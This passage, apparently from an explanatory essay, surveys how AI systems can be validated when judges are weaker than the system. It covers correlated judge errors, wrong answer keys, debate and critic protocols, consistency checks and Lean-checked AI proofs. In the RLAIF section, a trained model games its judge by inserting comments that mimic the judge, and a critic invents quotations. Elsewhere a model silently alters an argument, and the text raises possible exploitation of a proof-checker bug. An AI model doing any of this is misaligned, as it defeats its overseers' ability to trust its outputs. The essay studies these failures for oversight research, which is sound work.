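| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models in the third row were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, but mixing strong and weak models did. The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority is right. The mixed panel had a much higher effective number than the three leading models, yet its majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared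 with 93.3% for theirs.

Shared errors also affect comparisons between systems. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as separate evidence, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared after they counted each question only once.

Part of the measured correlation may come from wrong answer keys. If a stored answer is wrong, every judge that gets the question right appears to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, which moved the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the ten weaker judges, which already disagreed with more than a third of the labels, and wrong labels affect the correlation much more when judges are accurate. If 5% of the labels are wrong and each judge errs independently on 3% of the pairs, each judge will appear to be right about 92% of the time,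 and the errors will appear to have a correlation of about 0.59. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.56 for the three leading models. This does not show that 5% of their labels are wrong, but without an audit of the labels nobody can say how much of the measured correlation comes from the models' own errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of AI judge and finds that their errors are also correlated. Here too, the data cannot distinguish between possible causes such as shared training data, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters.

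### Wrong answers in the key

Audits have found many errors in answer keys written by specialists, just as OpenAI's audit found software tests that reject correct programs. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to check 321 chemistry and biology questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Published research can also be wrong, so a contradiction does not prove that the official answer is false. The exam's makers later ran their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

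One cause was hasty reviewing. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Another cause was probably that the makers chose questions that current models failed. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong stored answer, and that models match the stored answer on 80% of the sound questions and on none of the faulty ones. If the makers keep only the questions that models fail, they keep 190 of the 950 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. This filter concentrates errors more when the models are better.

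Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions of the exam. They confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A revision does not always mean the answer was wrong, because they also recorded faults in the wording and explanation. Eight language models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer was faulty. The models had therefore probably answered many of those questions correctly before, without receiving credit.

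The size of this gain calls for some caution. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops language models, and they used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but if a model's wrong answer persuaded them, the revised answer key now contains an error that other models may share.

Errors were just as common in FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred difficult unpublished problems, even though mathematics seems the field where experts should be most reliable. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a new version on June 12, 2026. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems, together 42% of the original 350. A typical problem takes a specialist several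 hours, so checking the answer key takes a lot of specialist time.

Most answers in FrontierMath are numbers or formulas, so a system is very unlikely to match a wrong one by luck. If a third of the stored answers had been wrong, a perfect system would have scored only about 0.67. The errors apparently distorted comparisons between models less, since scores rose after the corrections but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts. This would be expected if the wrong answers had lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

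A validator who doesn't have time to check a whole key might check only the questions on which the system and the key disagree, but this misses the errors they share. In the example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, if the system's errors were independent of the key's, reviewing the 140 disagreements would correct 95 wrong answers in the key. The system's score would rise from 0.86 to 0.955, close to its true accuracy of 0.95. If all 50 of the system's errors were also in the key, reviewing the disagreements would raise its score from 0.95 to 1.00 and leave those 50 errors in the key. To find shared errors, the validator also has to check a random sample of the questions on which the system and the key agree.

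## Must a validator be as able as the system?

To find errors that a system shares with its answer key, someone has to recognise wrong answers that nobody has disputed. If the system is better at the task than any available expert, it is not obvious who could do this. Perhaps only someone who could do the system's job is fit to check it. In *Towards the Validation of Inductive Learning Systems*, Grieser, Jantke and Lange (1998) proved something close to this for programs that learn functions from examples. They showed that anyone with enough expertise to validate all such programs also has enough to solve the learning problems without them.

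### Learning in the limit

The learner receives the values of an unknown function f one at a time: f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. After each value it outputs a hypothesis, which is a program meant to compute f. If the values begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, a learner will probably output a program that doubles the number each time. If the next value is 31, that hypothesis is wrong and the learner needs another. (The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 counts the regions into which a circle falls when one joins 1, 2, 3 and more points on its edge.)

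A learner learns f in the limit if it changes its hypothesis only finitely often and its final hypothesis gives the right value for every input. It need not be able to tell when it has reached that hypothesis, since the next value might always refute its current one.

The functions to be learned are total computable functions, those for which some program halts with the right value on every whole number. A learning problem is a set of such functions, and a learner solves the problem if it learns, in the limit, every function in the set.

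### The validation dialogue

Grieser, Jantke and Lange, in *Towards TCS Concepts for Characterizing Expertise in Learning Systems Validation*, a companion paper whose title abbreviates "theoretical computer science", divide the validator's work into three activities:

1. **Choosing test data.** The validator picks functions from the learning problem and decides how many values of each to reveal. The collection of tests keeps growing, so that the learner eventually faces every function with beginnings of every length.
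2. **Experimentation.** The validator feeds the values to the learner and records its hypothesis. He or she must be patient enough never to give up on a learner that would still have answered.
3. **Evaluation.** An expert marks each result 1 or 0, depending on whether it suggests that the learner can learn that function.

This dialogue never ends. It succeeds if the expert gives only finitely many zeros for each function, so the expert also reaches the right verdict only in the limit.

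Grieser and colleagues measure expertise using oracles, which are imaginary devices that correctly answer every question of one kind, even if no program could. The halting oracle, for example, tells whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. An expert's work requires at most the expertise of an oracle A if a program with access to A could do it. One can then compare the expertise needed for two tasks without knowing how experts think.

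Even the first two activities are demanding. No oracle is strong enough to choose complete test data for every learning problem. A validator that can read the learner's program needs the halting oracle to know how long to wait for every possible learner, and no oracle is enough if the validator sees only the learner's behaviour. The main theorem assumes that the validator has chosen the tests well and waited long enough, so it does not address these difficulties.

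### The theorem and why it holds

By the theorem, an expert with oracle A can evaluate every learner on every learning problem that some learner can solve if and only if a learner with oracle A can learn every total computable function in the limit. The halting oracle is enough for both. No program can do either without an oracle, so no program can replace the expert as evaluator.

The expert knows f and can run the learner's hypothesis on more and more inputs, so the expert will eventually see any wrong value it gives. The difficulty is that the hypothesis may run forever on some input, and the expert can never tell whether it is still going to give an answer.

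An expert who can evaluate all learners can also determine in the limit whether any given program halts on every input. For any program p, we can build a learner that ignores its data and always outputs the same hypothesis: "run p on the input, and if it halts, output 0". This learner has learned the constant function 0 if and only if p halts on every input, so evaluating the learner amounts to determining whether p does.

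That ability is enough to learn any total computable function f. The learner lists every pair of a program and a whole number m. Each pair stands for the conjecture that the program computes f and that, from the m-th verdict on, the expert always says the program halts on every input. A pair is refuted if the expert says otherwise at or after the m-th verdict, or if the program gives a value that differs from f's. At each stage, the learner outputs the program from the first pair not yet refuted. Every pair with a wrong program is eventually refuted, while each correct program has at least one pair that survives, so the output settles on a program that computes f. Grieser and colleagues credit the equivalence between these two abilities to a 1991 paper by Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum.

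### One system and one task

Grieser and colleagues see the theorem as evidence for the thesis that "validation is not simpler than doing the job itself", though they add that there may be no generally valid answer. The theorem is much narrower than the thesis, because it is about an expert who can evaluate all learners on all solvable problems.

For one learner and one learning problem, the correct verdict is either "success" or "failure". Either the program that always prints "success" or the one that always prints "failure" is therefore a perfect evaluator, even if nobody knows which. Oracles therefore cannot measure how much expertise it takes to validate a single system. They also measure only what is possible in principle, so the theorem has no bearing on how long a validation would take.

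The theorem also does not compare the validator with the system under test. The learner in the construction does almost nothing, yet evaluating it requires finding out whether p always halts. So a validator may need to be far more able than the system. It can also be far less able, since a powerful learner might output a hypothesis so simple that a student could see it is right.

Finally, the learner hands over a program with no argument for it. If the learner also had to supply a proof that the program always halts, the expert could check the proof instead of waiting. This would not cover every case, because no fixed set of axioms can prove halting for every program that always halts. But it would often make the expert's work much easier.

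### When checking is easier than finding

Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8051. Finding the two factors takes longer, because someone who tries the prime numbers in order fails 22 times before reaching 83. With numbers of many hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the factors.

The factors of a large number are a certificate, meaning extra information that makes an answer much easier to confirm than to find. A system that supplies certificates can be far more able than its validator. Whether a short certificate exists depends on the claim.

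| Claim | Certificate |
|---|---|
| 8051 is not prime | The factor 83 |
| A delivery van can visit all its customers in under 500 km | The route |
| No route under 500 km exists | No short one known in general |
| White can force checkmate in five moves | A reply to every defence, which means 810,000 lines if Black has 30 moves at each of four turns |
| This treatment is the best one for this patient | None, unless people agree on what "best" means |

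A claim that something exists often has a short certificate, the thing itself, but a claim that nothing better exists or that nothing has been missed often has no short one. Validators often care about claims of the second kind. A doctor can confirm that a program found a tumour by looking at the spot it marked, but has no such shortcut for confirming that a scan is clear.

Without certificates, people can be poor at checking. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge that rates teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in its output, experts caught only 44% of them and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. The experts could presumably have rated the videos themselves, so being able to do a task does not guarantee that a person will notice when it is done badly.

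### Proofs with an opponent

If a certificate is too long to read, an opponent can show the validator where to look. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a protocol called cross-examination. Alice carries out a long calculation and writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts the calculation or names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

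This works because a false final result requires at least one false step, which an honest Bob can name. If every step is right, a dishonest Bob has no false step to name. For a calculation of about a million steps, each combining two earlier yes-or-no results, the judge reads 23 bits instead of doing the calculation. Twenty of them identify the step Bob names, and the other three give that step's result and its two inputs.

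Debates with several turns can settle even harder questions. For the claim about checkmate in five moves, one debater can play White and the other Black, and the judge needs to look at only one of the 810,000 lines. If the claim is true, a perfect White wins whatever Black does; otherwise, a perfect Black survives. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build on an earlier result that such debates can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They prove that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

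These guarantees depend on White playing perfectly when the claim is true, and the basic theory gives both debaters unlimited computing power. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) discusses a "doubly efficient" protocol in which the debaters need only a feasible amount of time and the judge needs much less.

Debate can reduce a large question to a small one, but it still depends on the judge answering the small one correctly. That is easy when the small question is arithmetic, but in a debate about medical advice it may be whether four more months of life are worth the nausea. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats human judgement as an oracle that the protocol consults on individual questions, and tries to consult it rarely. If people are wrong about the question that decides the debate, the verdict can be wrong too.

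### Early experiments with debate

Real debaters, whether language models or people, do not argue perfectly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments. In 2018 Irving and others proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems and tried it on image classification. In 2022 Parrish and others had people debate questions about a long text in one or two turns, which did not help the judges. Debate did help in later experiments that showed the text to the debaters but not to the judge. The benefit shrank when the judge could see the text too, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge could not look up.

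Most of these studies compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an earlier finding that judges agree more with stronger advisers, which lowers their accuracy when the adviser may have been told to defend a wrong answer. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without being better than letting the judge decide alone.

Between 2022 and 2024, other researchers found that written critiques by language models, without a debate, helped people notice flaws in summaries and code. However, the models also reported flaws that did not exist.

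### A critic helps if the judge checks the criticism

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. In the debates, the strong model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the answer was right. The baseline was the same procedure without the critic. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

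| Task | Strong model (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
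| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, but with a critic it became much better at judging a stronger model's solutions. This is good evidence that a judge can be less able than the system it judges and still be useful.

In the two pairs that failed, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to offer. The judges also did less checking of their own. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. For gpt-oss-20B, they found such signs in 67–82% of the sampled verdicts without a critic and only 16–31% with one. The judge tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to tell which of these causes mattered more, or whether both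 reflect weaker models.

One critique helped the judges, but further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The critique mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers or, with Claude Opus 4.5, from rejecting right ones. Elasky and colleagues could tell who was right because a program can check the answers to both tasks. They leave open whether the same would happen with tasks such as designing an experiment.

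### A system that learns to fool its judge

A system may also be trained to get high ratings from its judge, and may then learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured this on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, one AI model rewards another during training. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the problems itself, and the model in training soon solved a larger share.

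| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Later in training, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but fell with the judge alone, even as rewards kept rising. The model trained with the judge alone had learned to insert comments that looked as if they came from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Stable accuracy is worth more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall.

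The critic could also fool the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, but this also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error in full. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

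### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 non-experts on ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft policy and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or an exchange in which one copy acted as a consultant, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

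| Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The rise after debate is statistically significant, but people who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more errors to correct. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

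The participants were right more often when they were more confident. Among those who had read debates, judgements made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were right 75% of the time, but these were only 28% of all judgements. A validator who relied only on these would judge more accurately but leave many more cases unjudged.

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% without debate to 90.4% with it, whereas the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of random guessing.

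*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19. The correlation between their final judgements and the truth was 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after consultancy. Neither correlation is high, and a validator would want much more evidence before relying on such judges alone.

An adversarial format may not suit the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative procedure in which two models work through their differences. The weakest AI judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Agreement between the two models is easier to follow than a dispute, but it leaves the judge without an opponent to point out a mistake both models share.

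### Teaching the experts

One can try to teach experts what they do not understand, instead of helping them to judge it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any human.

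The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's neural network, which represents each position as a long list of numbers. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a pattern in those numbers that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on positions that illustrated it. The pattern also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, as a sign that it was new to people.

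Each grandmaster first solved puzzles built from three or four of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to the grandmasters in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

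In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas "something new" and "not natural".

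All four improved, but the study is small and had no control group that practised on other positions. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The new puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

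The study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured how far the grandmasters came to agree with the program. If everything a panel knew about a field came from the system, the panel would share the system's errors and give it a perfect score. In chess, one can test a new idea independently by playing it against strong opponents and seeing who wins. A hospital that trained its doctors with a diagnostic program would need similar evidence from patients' outcomes before asking those doctors to rate the program.

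## What can be checked when nobody knows the answer?

Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. They usually test a program by running it on an input and comparing the output with the correct one. A "test oracle" is anything that can determine whether an output is correct, such as a table of known values, an older program or a person. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if its oracle is too difficult to use in practice. Such programs are common because people often write programs to find answers they don't have.

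A panel of experts is a test oracle with gaps and errors. Weyuker described what testers can do without a complete oracle. They can often reject an output without knowing the correct one. For example, a negative figure for the amount of water that flows down the Rhine in a year is wrong, whatever the true figure is. Testers can also write a second program independently from the same specification and compare the outputs. A disagreement means at least one program is wrong, but programs that agree may share an error.

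Programs can share errors even when their programmers never speak to each other. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

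### Answers that must fit together

A tester who has only one program can change an input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, then check whether the program's answer changes accordingly. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu (1998) called this *Metamorphic Testing*.

Suppose a tester has to check a program that computes sines, but has no table of sines. The tester knows that sin x = sin(180° − x), so the program should give the same value for 37° and 143°. If it returns 0.6018 and 0.6081, at least one is wrong, although the tester can't tell which. If it returns 0.6018 for both, it passes this check, and the tester can try other rules.

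| What the program really computes | Output for 37° | sin x = sin(180° − x) | sin(−x) = −sin x | sin² x + sin²(90° − x) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sine | 0.6018 | pass | pass | pass |
| Half the sine | 0.3009 | pass | pass | fail |
| The sine of five times the angle | −0.0872 | pass | pass | pass |

The third program is wrong for almost every angle but satisfies all three rules. It also gives the right value for 90°, so checking that known answer would not reveal the error either.

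*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests AI systems that may be better than any available judge, using rules of the form "if these inputs are related in this way, the right answers must be related in that way". If the system's answers break a rule, at least one of them is wrong, but answers that follow the rule may still be wrong.

Breaking a rule proves an error only if the rule is true, and a rule that requires identical answers is true only if the question has a single right answer. In the boiler example, a program that recommends the pump for fault 1 today and the thermostat tomorrow is inconsistent, but both answers are acceptable. For questions with more than one acceptable answer, the validator needs a weaker rule, for example that the program must not recommend a part one day and call it irrelevant the next.

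Violations can narrow the bounds on a score. In the earlier test of 100 cases, with 20 unjudged, the true score was between 0.72 and 0.92. Suppose the 20 unjudged cases form ten pairs of related questions, and the system contradicts itself in four of the pairs. Then at least four of the 20 answers are wrong, which lowers the upper bound to 0.88. The lower bound stays at 0.72 however many pairs are consistent.

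### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. It scores each position from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (that player wins), with 0 for a draw. They compared its scores for positions that should have the same value. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making that move can't change who is winning.

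| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions | Differs by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the positions of White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

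If two evaluations of equivalent positions differ by more than 0.5, at least one must be wrong by more than 0.25. This happened in about 180 of the rotated or reflected positions. The failure rate for these positions is not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers generated them artificially and counted the largest difference over seven rotations and reflections. But one of the failures came from a master-level game. Leela recommended a rook move that let the opponent force checkmate, and its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% once the move was played.

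Eight times as much search reduced the number of Leela's inconsistent evaluations only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues deliberately looked for positions that Leela evaluated inconsistently, they found up to nine times as many as with random positions. The measured rate of inconsistency therefore depends heavily on how the tester chooses the cases, and a low rate on ordinary positions does not rule out a high rate on positions an opponent would choose.

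They also tested forecasts by two older language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. A world record in the 100-metre sprint can only stay the same or improve, so a forecast for a later year should never be slower than one for an earlier year. The models' forecasts of sporting records often broke this rule. In a third experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to release suspects on bail, and it was sometimes more likely to release a suspect after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's criminal record.

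The bail experiment differs from the other two because its rule, that further crimes never favour a suspect, is a judgement about law. A record for best performance, by contrast, cannot get worse by definition. Almost everyone would accept the bail rule, but someone still has to make that judgement. Using such a rule has an advantage over asking an ordinary panel, because experts can often agree on the rule even when they disagree about every individual suspect.

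A program can satisfy all four chess rules and still be useless. One that evaluates every position as a draw would have no violations in 1.4 million tests.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Among systems that people build, the more consistent ones may tend to be more accurate, even though a useless program can also be consistent. Paleka and colleagues (2025) looked for this connection in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measure a forecaster's inconsistency by how much profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, the gambler can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one on each party, that pay a dollar if that party wins. The gambler takes in $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so the profit is at least 20 cents.

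In one study, forecasters with better consistency scores also tended to have better accuracy scores once the events were decided. Validators can therefore use consistency to compare forecasters early, since it can be measured the day the forecasts are made. But a correlation across a group can have exceptions, such as a forecaster whose beliefs are coherent but false.

The correlation may also disappear if developers train for consistency. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that reward a model when its sampled answers to a question agree. It warns that such rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

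Agreement between a model's answers can rise while its accuracy falls. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two samples agree with probability 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. If training rewards the majority answer until the model always gives it, agreement rises to 100% and accuracy falls from 40% to zero. The same training raises accuracy on questions where the right answer is the majority answer. A validator cannot tell from agreement which kind of question the model was trained on.

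### What a computer-checked proof settles

Consistency checks can prove that a system is wrong but not that it is right. By contrast, if Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, whether or not any person could have found the proof or can follow it. A rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false, since the file may just contain a small slip. To establish that a conjecture is false, someone has to prove its negation.

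A proof can raise the lower bound of a score. If five of the 20 unjudged answers in the test had accepted proofs, and the formal statements expressed the right claims, the lower bound would rise from 0.72 to 0.77. The upper bound would not change, since an answer without a proof could still be right.

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians had to deal with many such proofs at once. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. An unreleased OpenAI system had produced a proof that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account that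 its agents needed about 88 hours for the proof and that GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean.

Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the proof uses an outside force to push the fluid. Clay's statement of the problem allows this, but the case without a force remained open. On September 11, Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not hurry its review. Clay's rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians.

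### A written proof and a different Lean proof

OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they differ, so a reader can't assume that the code verifies the paper.

One difference is in an estimate that bounds the size of a function and its derivatives (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on). To bound the first m derivatives of the result, the paper's lemma requires m + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The two proofs also use different infinite sums. Another estimate differs in both its statement and its proof.

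Bastounis and colleagues also use a school-level example to show how such a mismatch can hide an error. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In a deliberately wrong proof, they factorise the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and state that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which is valid, but the written argument is still wrong.

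They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether blow-up is possible can rely on the Lean code, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma in other work has to check its written proof in the traditional way.

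### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that the model worked on roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the company published only the results it considered significant. Readers therefore cannot tell from the collection alone how often the model's attempts fail.

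About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. That leaves nearly 400 papers without any. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that the company revised fourteen others and that about 42% of the main results were formalised.

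A day after the release, three of the nearly 400 papers had been withdrawn. That share, less than 1%, counts only errors already found, and few people could have read the papers by then, so it is not an error rate.

Even the papers with Lean code needed further checks. Xena recommends several tests before trusting AI-written code, and reported on November 12 that nobody had yet done them systematically for OpenAI's collection. Lean has also had a soundness bug, an error that could make it accept an invalid proof. A system rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to exploit such a bug.

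### Seventeen million lines that nobody has read

These tests were soon applied to a much larger problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper.

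The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. Its members had checked four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had repeated this and obtained the same exported proof.
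3. The code proves that statement and not a different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The exported proof is valid according to several proof checkers by different people, in different programming languages.

The first point matters because the formal statement existed before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make the proof easier. The fourth uses Weyuker's idea of an independent second program. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. Knight and Leveson found that such versions can still fail together, but two of the checkers also have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they never accept a false proof.

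The evidence for the claims of these months differs a good deal:

| Claim | What the claimants released | What others had confirmed by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force | Paper and Lean code | Clay calls it apparently settled; the paper and the code contain different arguments |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Papers, about 45% with Lean code | No systematic tests of the Lean code by November 12; three papers withdrawn |
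| The existence part of the Yang–Mills problem in physics | About a million lines of Lean; the 1,147-page written proof was not released | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean statement matches the problem |
| The Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean and a short note | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force | A 79-page paper without a data file that one step needs | Nothing, as nobody can check it fully until the file appears |

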